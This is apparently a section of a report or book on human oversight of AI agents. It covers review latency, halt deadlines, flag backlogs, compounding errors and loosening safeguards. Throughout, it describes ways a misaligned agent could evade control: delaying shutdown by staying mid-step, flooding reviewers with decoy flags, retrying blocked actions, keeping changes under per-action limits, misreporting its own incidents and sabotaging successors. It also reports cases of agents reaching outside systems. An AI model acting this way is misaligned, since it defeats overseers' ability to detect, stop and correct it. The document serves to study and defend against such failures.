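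### Stopping before the work is safe

An agent that is eager to finish may stop too soon. Suppose the database agent checks the first thousand records, finds no errors and reports that the copy has passed. It then switches the traffic and deletes the old records in the proper order. The rule to verify before deleting has not helped, because the agent ended the verification early. The company has to specify what a verification must cover to count as successful.

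An agent can also end a safeguard too soon. If the company freezes changes to the old records during the move, the freeze has to last until the new database takes over. If the agent lifts it after the verification but before the switch, customers can make changes that never reach the new database. Each of the agent's commands may succeed, and the loss may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

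People can also stop an agent too soon. Suppose an agent corrects 50,000 addresses by deleting the old entries and then writing the new ones. If an engineer kills it between the two steps, the company has no addresses. It would still have a full set if the engineer had stopped the agent before the deletion or after the writing. Carlucci and colleagues link this pattern to people who kill an agent that is working normally or before it is clearly unresponsive. But an engineer with an excellent reason to kill an agent could interrupt it at the same point.

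Engineers can often remove this danger by changing the operation. The agent could write the new entries before deleting the old ones, or use a database transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An engineer can then kill the agent at any point without leaving the addresses half replaced.

When an operation crosses several services that don't share transactions, the software might let the agent finish its current step before stopping. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an unresponsive process can indefinitely delay any shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation. A misaligned agent could also delay the shutdown by making sure that it was always in the middle of a step.

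The software therefore needs a deadline that the agent can't extend. If the stop command comes at time $t_s$, the current step would end at $t_e$ and the agent has a grace period of $g$, the software halts it at

$$t_{\text{halt}} = \min(t_e,\ t_s + g)$$

The grace period should be as long as the longest legitimate step that can't safely stop halfway. During it, the software should allow only the calls that complete that step, or the agent could use the time for something else. If the step is unfinished at the deadline, the software halts the agent anyway, and someone may have to repair the result. For Yue's inbox, the right grace period would have been zero, because deleting emails can safely stop at any point.

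## When an agent acts faster than people can review

A stop command with a firm deadline only helps if it comes in time. Before anyone can send it, a monitor or a person has to notice what the agent is doing, and someone has to decide to stop it. An agent can issue a tool call every few seconds, so it may finish the harmful part of its work before the command is sent.

### The race between response and harm

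Let $T_{\text{detect}}$ be the time from an agent's action until a monitor or a person notices it, $T_{\text{decide}}$ the time it then takes to choose a response, and $T_{\text{execute}}$ the time until that response takes effect. Their sum is the review latency, $L$. Let $T_{\text{harm}}$ be the time to harm, which runs from the action until nobody can prevent its harm any more. Review after the fact works only if

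$$L = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{execute}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose the database agent deletes the old customer records too early, and the database keeps deleted tables for an hour before erasing them. A monitor raises the alarm after 10 minutes, an engineer takes 20 minutes to understand it, and restoring the table takes another 15. The company gets its records back with 15 minutes to spare. If the engineer is away for half an hour when the alarm is raised, the records are erased before they can be restored. If the agent had instead emailed the records to a stranger, the time to harm would have been close to zero, too short for any review after the fact to prevent it.

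Raftari proposes testing this under a realistic workload, with several runs at once, by comparing the latency of alerts and stops with the shortest time to harm that testers observe. The shortest time is the right one to use because a company that responds fast enough on average will still be too late for the quickest harms. Raftari concludes that software must pause the agent before consequential actions. The time to harm then doesn't start until the reviewer approves.

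Other industries have long made the same comparison. In chemical plants, the process safety time is the period between a failure, such as a broken cooling pump, and the moment by which the response must be complete to prevent an accident. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines a similar fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from a fault to the earliest point at which a dangerous event could occur if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and react to it within this interval. For a steering fault, the interval may be a fraction of a second, so engineers build an automatic response that doesn't rely on the driver.

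Engineers can calculate how fast a reactor heats up, and that rate doesn't depend on whether anyone is on duty. A misaligned agent, however, can choose the action with the shortest time to harm, or act when nobody is on duty. A company therefore has to work out $T_{\text{harm}}$ from the worst thing the agent could do with its tools. If one of those tools sends email to outsiders, $T_{\text{harm}}$ is a few seconds.

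### Actions completed before a stop

An agent that performs $r$ actions per second completes about

$$N = rL$$

further actions before a stop takes effect. At one action every two seconds, a latency of 30 minutes allows 900 actions and a latency of 35 seconds allows 17. If 100 agents have the same fault and one order stops them all, the numbers rise to 90,000 and 1,750. This is a realistic concern, because Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

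The more actions an agent takes, the more work someone has to check afterwards. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per action, checking 900 actions takes two and a half hours. The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, though, because a single action can do all the damage and most of the others might only read files.

### What the published times measure

AI companies have published several response times, but they measure them between different start and end points. Carlucci and colleagues put the delay before people review a coding agent's work at about 30 minutes, a figure they take from OpenAI's account of its internal monitoring. That half hour starts when the session ends. An agent that runs for eight hours and acts every two seconds has therefore finished all 14,400 actions before the half hour begins. The delay before review is 8.5 hours for its first action, 30 minutes for its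 last, and 4.5 hours on average.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, read OpenAI's account differently. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), they take the 30 minutes to be the time within which an automated monitor checks a finished session, after which people review what it has flagged. If they are right, human review starts later than Carlucci and colleagues assume.

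Monitoring after the session can also be too late to keep unsafe code out of the shared codebase. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a reviewer may approve and merge the agent's changes before the monitor's risk score arrives. By then, automated systems may have picked up the changes and passed them on.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a much shorter time of 35 seconds to stop a research job's output, counted from the order to halt. *Control Room*, OpenAI's post about the system that carries out these orders, also counts from "a decision to intervene". The figure therefore covers $T_{\text{execute}}$ but not detection or decision. Model output also stops if the system itself fails, so agents don't keep running with no way to halt them.

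An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows how long the other stages can take. An agent had used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timings, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff killed the run "2.5 hours later". If the 2.5 hours start with the review, the response took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, long enough for 5,040 actions at one every two seconds. Almost nine-tenths of that time would have come after the review began. The timings don't show whether staff spent those hours deciding what to do or trying to stop the run. If they were deciding, a 35-second halt would have made little difference.

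| Published time | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes (OpenAI's internal monitoring) | End of the session | Review by a person, or by the monitor on Apollo's reading |
| Up to 15 minutes (chatbot incident) | The agent's behaviour | The monitor's flag |
| 3 minutes (chatbot incident) | The flag | A person starts reviewing |
| 2.5 hours (chatbot incident) | Probably the start of that review | The run is dead |
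| 30 minutes (OpenAI's rule for severe alerts) | The alert | Staff dismiss the alert or pause the activity |
| 35 seconds (OpenAI's halt system) | The decision to intervene | Model output stops |
| Usually within a week (Anthropic) | The agent produces the transcript | A person reviews it |

Unlike the others, Anthropic's reviews are meant to show how a model tends to behave. A week is soon enough for that, though far too late to stop a run, and Anthropic shortens the delay to a few days when a model is newly deployed.

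OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a full response would take under its current rules. If detection takes 15 minutes, as in the chatbot incident, staff use the full 30 minutes allowed for a severe alert, and the halt takes 35 seconds, the total is 45 minutes and 35 seconds. An agent that acts every two seconds would complete 1,367 actions in that time, only 17 of them during the halt. Earlier detection or a quicker decision could therefore prevent hundreds of actions, while a faster halt would prevent very few.

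### When cases arrive faster than people review them

These times describe single cases, and a team that handles one case quickly can still fall behind when there are many. Let $\lambda$ be the number of cases that arrive each week and $\mu$ the number that reviewers can finish. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$, the backlog after $t$ weeks is

$$Q(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

and it grows without limit. With 60 arrivals and 50 reviews a week, the backlog after a year is 520 cases, and a new case waits more than ten weeks. Each review may still take only minutes once it starts.

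Waits become long even before cases arrive faster than a team can review them. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is $1/(\mu - \lambda)$, where $\mu$ is the rate at which the team can finish reviews and $\lambda$ is the rate at which cases arrive. For a team that can finish 50 cases a week, this is about 17 hours with 40 arrivals a week, 34 hours with 45, and a full week with 49. A team that looks efficient because it is busy almost all the time may therefore already be too slow.

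At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50, according to Pistillo and colleagues. At that pace, people would need 38 years to read a single week's flags. Other automated systems prevent this backlog by filtering and summarising the flags before people see any. About 1,999 of every 2,000 flags never reach a person, so the speed of human review makes no difference to them. Human review therefore depends on whether the filter picks the right 50, and Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review that follows them.

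The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, and many of the 100,000 flags may be false alarms. OpenAI's figures suggest that the number of serious cases can be manageable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months and none at the highest level. That is about 46 a week, close to the number of transcripts that people read at Anthropic. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the monitor.

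A surge of flags could overwhelm reviewers who cope well in normal weeks. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which would take nearly two years to read at 50 a week. They accept that reviewers would speed up in an emergency, but even at ten times the usual pace, the review would take ten weeks.

A misaligned agent could cause such a surge on purpose by triggering many minor flags around one serious action. Sorting flags by severity helps, because serious cases can then skip the queue, but only if the sorting software recognises them as serious.

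Reviewers can also keep up by reading less carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes the problem partly to volume, because agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. If reviewers approve requests without reading them properly, the measured latency falls but the review gets worse.

A company that reports how fast its reviewers work should also report how much they miss. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar by showing staff images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens while they work. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

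### The speed hazard and its three constraints

Carlucci and colleagues list this problem as one of their eight hazards, H-6. It arises when the agent's "operational velocity" exceeds the latency with which its overseers detect problems and intervene. They attach three constraints to it:

- The time that oversight needs to detect and intervene must be shorter than the agent's operational velocity for any safety-relevant action.
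- If the agent outpaces its overseers anyway, the system must detect this and slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up.
- If losses have occurred, the system must halt the agent, audit everything it did while oversight lagged, repair the harm, and change the design before the agent resumes.

The first constraint compares a time with a speed, which is like asking whether 30 minutes is shorter than 50 kilometres per hour. The hazard has the same flaw. The intention is clear enough, though, and there are two ways to restate it. One is the inequality above: for every safety-relevant action, $L$ must be less than $T_{\text{harm}}$. The other limits how much an agent can do before anyone intervenes:

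$$rL \le N_{\max}$$

Here $r$ counts only safety-relevant actions, and $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of them that the company could still put right.

Speed alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, so a company needs both a limit on the number of actions and a way to review them before they become final. Suppose an agent makes one bank transfer a day, each transfer becomes final after five minutes, and review takes an hour. The agent easily stays within the limit, but every wrong transfer is final before anyone looks at it. A coding agent that changes 900 files in half an hour is much faster, but if it works in a private copy of the codebase that nobody uses until a reviewer has approved it, its changes can't do harm before the review.

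The second constraint requires the system to detect when human review is too slow to prevent harm, so the company has to know its review latency and the time to harm. It can measure the latency in drills by planting a fault and timing the response. The time to harm is harder to establish because it differs between tools and the worst case may never have happened.

Outsiders have little information about either. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies regularly disclose the time from alert to intervention. The public would get only a summary, because the details could help an attacker, and an auditor would get the full data. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report to the US government the combined time from action to flag, from flag to review and from review to repair. A sudden rise in that total could warn officials that reviewers are losing control of an incident.

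### Whether speed makes timing faults harder to prevent

Barrett and colleagues think wrong timing and duration could be particularly hard to overcome because of the difference in speed between AI systems and people. In their model, the human gives the badly timed command, such as a shutdown that comes too late. If information arrives too quickly for a person to react, they have to predict what the AI will do and act in advance. Barrett and colleagues expect such predictions to be poor when the system is both complex and fast. If the AI is also working against its controller, the outcome depends partly on which of them can observe, decide and act faster.

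This judgement is plausible, but Barrett and colleagues don't compare the four types of unsafe control action to support it. Speed alone can't make timing and duration worse than the rest, because an agent can carry out a command that was wrong from the start just as quickly as a premature one. Timing faults are harder to review because the command itself can look routine. An order to send customer records to a stranger looks wrong whenever it appears, but a reviewer needs time to check whether the verification has passed before recognizing that an order to delete the old customer table is premature. Timing faults therefore tend to lengthen $T_{\text{decide}}$ when the agent's speed has already left little time to decide.

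One reply to Barrett and colleagues is that agents spend much of their time waiting. Anthropic reports that sessions with its model Claude are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. An agent that is active for a fifth of the time, and acts every two seconds while active, completes 180 actions in 30 minutes instead of 900. This gives reviewers less to check, and some of the pauses give people a chance to check it. But the pauses don't lengthen the time to harm of any single action. The agent can still perform 17 actions in an active 35 seconds, and one of them may be the deletion.

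These pauses may also not last. An agent that is idle for 80% of a session could finish five times as fast without them, and Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to remove the idle time.

Slow physical processes give more lasting protection, but only against harms where the delay comes between the agent's command and the harm. If an agent sets a furnace too high, the furnace may take 20 minutes to reach a dangerous temperature, and someone can turn it down in that time. But if an agent waits six hours for a database to finish copying and then deletes the original, the wait comes before the dangerous command, and the deletion still takes effect in seconds.

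The other reply is that oversight can also run at machine speed. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested a system that looks for incidents after each step an agent takes and, if it finds one, has the agent contain and repair the damage. They measured the following average times in seconds:

| Agent | Agent's own execution | Check | Containment and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
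| Does household tasks | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 |
| Uses a web browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 |

Detection and response together took between 17 and 38 seconds, far less than any of the published times that include a human decision. The agent waits for the check to finish before taking its next step, so at most one harmful step gets through before detection. The system detected over 90% of incidents and raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but safe household and browser tasks took 40 to 44% longer with the system running.

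These results show that detection and decision don't have to take minutes. But the check comes after the step, so it can't prevent immediate harm. For incidents such as deleted files, Xiao and colleagues could test only whether the system would prevent a repeat. The design also relies on the agent to judge whether it has caused an incident. That is reasonable for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but a misaligned agent could report that nothing was wrong. Overseers of such an agent need a separate monitor, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors built from similar models may share the agent's blind spots or collude with it.

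A monitor that blocks actions before they run avoids the delay in review. After Claude models entered real outside systems during tests, Anthropic described classifiers that block suspicious tool calls as they happen, end the task and alert a person. According to Pistillo and colleagues, such monitors usually block only the single action, and agents then keep looking for a way around the block at machine speed.

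What happens after a block therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a monitor catches each forbidden attempt with a probability of 99%, attempts are independent, and the agent makes one every two seconds until someone stops it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,rL}$$

If a person takes 30 minutes to stop the run, the agent gets 900 attempts and is almost certain to succeed. If stopping it takes 35 seconds, the chance of success is about 16%. If the software ends the run at the first blocked attempt, the agent can succeed only if its first attempt does, so the chance is 1%.

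If runs end automatically, false alarms will end some useful work. Ending them automatically also requires a rule that software can apply without a person. That rule is easy to write for the database, where it can forbid deletion before a successful verification. It is much harder to write for an email to a supplier that might reveal a trade secret. A person may need ten minutes to decide whether it does, and the supplier will already have the email by then unless the software holds it back.

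## How small steps add up over long tasks

A monitor that checks each tool call separately may find almost nothing wrong with a task that ends badly. Small steps can add up to serious harm in three ways. The agent gets many chances to make one bad mistake, changes that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together, and later steps may build on earlier errors.

### Many chances to make one mistake

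If each step has a probability $p$ of a serious fault, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such fault in $n$ steps is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,000 steps in 33 minutes. To keep the risk over that half hour below 1%, the fault rate would have to be about one in 100,000 steps.

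One objection is that errors aren't independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes independent errors as the textbook picture and cites work that contradicts it. In that work, coding agents show measurable signs of strain before they fail, and failures cluster at particular stages of a task.

When faults cluster, fewer tasks go wrong, but those that do go wrong have more faults. At a fault rate of 0.1%, 1,000 steps produce one fault on average, whether or not the faults are independent. But if faults come in bursts of ten, only about 10% of such tasks contain any, and those that do contain ten. The formula is no use for an agent that chooses when to cause a fault, because the timing isn't left to chance.

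Failures also depend on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from bad luck at each step, far fewer tasks would have such consistent results.

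A company cannot work out a safe number of steps in one field and use it in another. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), agents that act in a physical or simulated space may break down abruptly on tasks that need only a few actions, while web agents can remain reliable over a similar number.

### How long agents' tasks are

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, not how long the agent runs or how many steps it takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions.

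*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

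Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). OpenAI had written in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated research intern able to do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. These reports are compatible, since an agent may complete some tasks of several days and still fail about half of the shorter ones.

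Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do inside companies. A reconstruction from benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time) of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, an 80% success rate at 12 minutes would fall to 11% at two hours ($0.8^{10}$), and lower for longer tasks. But agents finish 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours. The 12-minute and 46% figures may come from somewhat different samples, but the gap between 11% and 46% is large enough to count against a constant failure rate.

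These all measure success, and a failed task isn't necessarily harmful. An agent can fail a task just by giving up, or complete it by stealing the answer.

### Whether agents behave worse in longer tasks

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested whether longer interactions expose more unsafe behavior by running the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten. In each turn, a simulated attacker addressed the agent and the agent replied. An AI judge decided whether each episode was unsafe.

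| Scenarios | Unsafe with up to 4 turns | Unsafe with up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Long-horizon instability (accumulated errors over several steps) | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Fourteen other kinds of risk together | 30.9% | 35.5% |

Unsafe conduct rose with length, especially where errors could accumulate. But it rose much less than it would have if every turn had carried the same independent risk, which would have made about 76% of all episodes unsafe after ten turns. Part of the difference is because some episodes ended before the limit. The agent probably also resisted the attacker in many scenarios, however long the attacker kept trying.

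*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 35 scenarios with a simulated user who adapted each request to the agent's last reply. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a sales report, then asks for individual customers' records, then claims that a manager has approved the request, and finally asks the agent to send the data outside the company. The interactions lasted 14.7 turns on average, and some agents did something forbidden only after several safe steps. The overall rate of unsafe outcomes was 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover interactions of all lengths, so they don't measure the effect of length.

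Both experiments put an attacker in the conversation, so extra turns also meant extra persuasion. They are good evidence that some agents give in under sustained pressure, but much weaker evidence about an agent that works alone for a thousand steps, where the pressure comes from obstacles in the task.

### Changes that are acceptable one at a time

Suppose the company lets its database agent delete up to 50 suspected duplicate records per call. If the agent makes 200 such calls, it deletes 10,000 records without ever breaking the rule. Let $d_i$ be the size of change $i$, $d$ the limit on a single change and $D$ the most the system can absorb. A check on single changes enforces $d_i \le d$, but safety requires

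$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \le D$$

If every change is as large as the rule allows, the total passes $D$ after about $D/d$ steps.

The total effect of many small errors depends on their direction as well as their size. Suppose an agent settles 10,000 invoices and gets each one wrong by a dollar. If the errors are randomly too high or too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 100 dollars, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number. If every error favours the same customer, the total is off by 10,000 dollars, though no single invoice looks worse than in the first case. An agent with aims of its own has a reason to err in one direction, and if it knows the limit on a single change, it can keep each change just below that limit.

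To catch small steps that add up, a monitor has to keep a running total. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safeguards for coding agents don't include one. Code review judges each change separately, and under the published frameworks nobody is responsible for checking how far many small changes have loosened the rules as a whole.

### Errors that later steps build on

Suppose a coding agent wrongly assumes that a company stores its prices in dollars, when they are in euros. It writes ten files on that assumption. When it writes more code it reads the existing files first and copies the assumption into new ones. If the number of affected files grows by a share $g$ per step, then after $n$ steps it is

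$$x_n = x_0(1+g)^n$$

At 1% per step, ten files become 27 after 100 steps, or 2.7 times as many.

A reviewer who removes a share $c$ of the errors every $k$ steps prevents growth only if $(1-c)(1+g)^k < 1$, or

$$c > 1 - (1+g)^{-k}$$

With a review every 100 steps, the reviewer has to remove more than 63% of the errors. (The match with the 63% chance of a fault above comes from the arithmetic: both numbers are close to $1 - 1/e$.) A reviewer who removes half of them each time will find about 35% more at each review than at the one before. The required share rises steeply when reviews are further apart:

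| Steps between reviews | Time at one step every two seconds | Growth between reviews | Share a review must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 min 40 s | 1.6 times | 39% |
| 100 | 3 min 20 s | 2.7 times | 63% |
| 200 | 6 min 40 s | 7.3 times | 86% |
| 500 | 16 min 40 s | 145 times | 99.3% |

The condition assumes that the growth rate is constant, that reviews take effect immediately and remove the same share of errors each time, and that reviewers introduce no errors. It also leaves out new errors. If reviews every 100 steps remove 80% of the errors but ten new ones survive each cycle, the number settles at about 22 instead of falling to zero. Growth also can't stay exponential for long, because a codebase has a limited number of files that errors can spread to.

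Reviews may also get worse as they cover more steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well AI models judge each step of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, and their accuracy on single steps fell by 4 to 13. When later steps build on the first error, it is the most important one for a reviewer to find.

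A serious objection to this model is that agents also correct their own mistakes. If the agent repairs a share $h$ of the remaining errors at each step, the number of errors shrinks whenever $(1+g)(1-h) < 1$. When the growth rate $g$ is 1%, any repair rate above about 0.99% is enough. With a repair rate of 2%, only 36% of the errors are left after 100 steps. The 1% growth rate is an illustration, and on many tasks the net rate is probably negative, since an agent that runs its code and reads the error messages will fix many of its mistakes.

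But an agent can repair only what it recognises as an error. In the example, the code runs even with the wrong currency. Earlier mistakes can also change what the agent takes to be its task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents drifted from their assigned goals over more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Every agent tested tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure. The report links this drift to a growing tendency to continue the patterns already in the agent's record of the session.

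*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a stock-trading simulation where they had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift instead of correcting it. A company that has one agent continue another's work may therefore pass on the first agent's errors.

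Resistance to drift has a drawback, because it would make a misaligned agent better at pursuing a hidden aim. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to hold on to a goal over a long session currently limits the danger from deceptive ones. A misaligned agent also can't be expected to correct a deviation that serves its purpose.

### Safeguards that loosen together

Reviews limit errors only if they stay as strict as they were. Carlucci and colleagues examined this by modelling a coding agent's workplace with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which describes a system as a set of linked activities whose results vary from day to day. Analysts use it to find ordinary variations that combine to cause an accident even though nothing has failed. The model has four main activities: a developer assigns the work, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks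 decide whether to accept it, and monitors examine the agent's sessions. Two further activities supply the computers and set the rules.

In a pattern called correlated control drift, people adjust each safeguard for sensible reasons over weeks and months. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. The adjustments all respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and alert fatigue, so they all weaken the safeguards.

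A small loosening of each safeguard can have a large combined effect. Suppose four independent safeguards each miss 10% of faults, so one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate doubles to 20%, 16 faults in 10,000 get through. Even more get through if the safeguards also start to miss the same faults.

Codebase saturation is a feedback loop. The agent adds code, tests and documentation to the codebase, then reads them as background for its next task. Reviewers also use them to judge what normal code looks like. If the agent has a systematic bias, that bias gradually enters the tests that should catch it. The condition for this already exists, since Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. That doesn't show that any bias has entered the tests. A company could find out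 by keeping some tests that no agent has written or can edit, and checking whether their results diverge over time from those of the agent's tests.

Two other problems weaken review but don't build up in this way. A new model may come into use while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code also tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

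Carlucci and colleagues drew all four patterns, like the rest of their analysis, from public documents and have not observed any of them. This limits the analysis because FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it leaves out an agent that deliberately encourages the drift, for example by behaving so well that staff relax a rule. Companies could check for drift by tracking the number and age of permission exceptions and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

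### Models that help build their successors

The same feedback could run from one model to the next. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which misaligned agents help develop their successors and pass the misalignment on. Such an agent could corrupt its successor's training data or reward signals. It could also sabotage the tests, so that the company deploys the successor without noticing the fault. Each generation would then be more capable than the last and do more of the work on the next one.

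If each successor inherited the whole fault and added half as much again, the company would have to remove at least a third of the total in every generation to prevent growth. Misalignment has no agreed scale, so nobody can put real numbers into this calculation. The cycle illustrates what could happen, and Pistillo and colleagues don't claim to have observed it.

Some of its parts have better evidence. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Standard tests also failed to distinguish ordinary Claude models from "Hacker-Opus", a model deliberately trained to be misaligned, which suggests that companies could miss an inherited fault. The trading experiment shows that one agent can pick up another's drift, though it did so by reading a record rather than through training.

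The feedback could also help the company. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and an aligned model might find faults in its successor that people would miss. Whether the feedback helps or harms then depends heavily on whether the first model to get this much influence is aligned, and on whether anyone can tell.

### Writing earlier actions into an STPA entry

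STPA examines one command at a time, but it can account for accumulation because the context of an entry can include previous actions, as in the rule to verify before deleting. For the agent that removes duplicate customers, an entry could read: "The agent deletes another batch of records when its deletions since the last human check already total 1% of the customer table [H-1]." H-1 is the hazard defined earlier, that the company has no complete and correct copy of its records. The constraint is that the agent must not delete another batch once its deletions have reached that total.

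The deletion in this entry may be no different from the first one of the day, and unsafe only because of what came before it. The analyst would record the number of risky attempts if the danger comes from repeated chances, or the number of steps since someone compared the work with an outside standard if errors build on one another. Software that enforces the constraint has to keep the count itself. It should also attach the count to the customer table rather than to the agent, because otherwise an agent could reset the count by starting a new session or by sharing the deletions among several agents.

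Analysts still have to think of the right history to record, and every variable they add multiplies the number of contexts to examine. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in systems that learn by trial and error, where analysing every combination of state and action at once is impractical. Its method is to split a long task into phases and look for unsafe actions in each. For a delivery drone, the phases were take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and descent and landing.

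An analyst could divide the database move in the same way. But Senczyszyn and colleagues test each phase in isolation, and the drone starts the obstacle test at a fixed distance from the obstacle. Such a test can miss errors carried over from an earlier phase. The drone might arrive too fast, or the agent might begin the deletion with a faulty record of what it has verified. Testers can catch more of these errors by starting each phase from the states in which earlier phases actually ended, including the bad ones.

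## Points of no return

Badly timed commands and accumulated errors do the most damage when they push a system past the point where anyone can still correct the problem. Once an airliner reaches a speed called V1 during take-off, too little runway remains for it to stop, so the crew should take off even if an engine has failed. Braking may have been the right response to the same failure a second earlier. Leveson and Thomas list deceleration after V1 as a hazard, with a matching constraint that forbids it.

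### The last moment to brake

V1 is the highest speed during an aircraft's takeoff at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as applying the brakes, and still stop in the distance available. The pilot therefore has to decide to stop before V1. Many people call V1 the "decision speed", a name that Lacagnina (2011), in *High Time to Redefine V1*, argues is dangerously misleading. US regulators dropped the name in about 1998, but accident investigators in several countries were still using it in 2011.

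The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) accounts for the pilot's reaction time in its rules for V1, the take-off decision speed. The manufacturer assumes that an engine fails at a certain speed and adds the speed the aircraft gains while the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. V1 must be at least this total. It is also the lowest speed from which the aircraft can safely continue the take-off after the engine failure. The crew should therefore always be able to stop safely before V1 or continue safely after it.

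In March 2017, the crew of an MD-83 airliner in Ypsilanti, Michigan, could neither take off nor stop on the runway. Days earlier, a windstorm had jammed part of the parked aircraft's elevator, the tail surface that raises the nose, and the crew's checks couldn't reveal the fault. According to the US accident investigators' announcement, *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (NTSB, 2019), the aircraft reached 158 mph about 5,000 feet down a 7,500-foot runway. This was V1, the maximum speed at which a crew can start to abort and still stop on the runway. Seconds later the captain tried to lift the nose, found that the aircraft wouldn't fly, and aborted. It left the runway at about 115 mph, crossed 950 feet of safety area, hit a fence and stopped beyond a road. None of the 116 people on board had serious injuries.

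The captain was right to break the rule against braking after V1, because the rule assumes that the aircraft can fly. The NTSB's *Rejected takeoff and runway excursion at Willow Run Airport, Ypsilanti, Michigan* describes the decision as "timely and appropriate". It also credits the safety area, which the airport had added a decade earlier. The crew could have stopped safely at any time before V1, but they had no reason to until they learned of the fault, and by then the aircraft had passed that speed.

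### Recoverable states

Control theory has a general definition of such points. Let $K$ be the set of states in which no loss has occurred, and let $x(t)$ be the state of the system at time $t$. A state $x_0$ is recoverable if some available sequence of actions $u$ keeps the system in $K$ from then on:

$$R = \{\,x_0 \in K \mid \text{there is a } u \text{ such that } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\,\}$$

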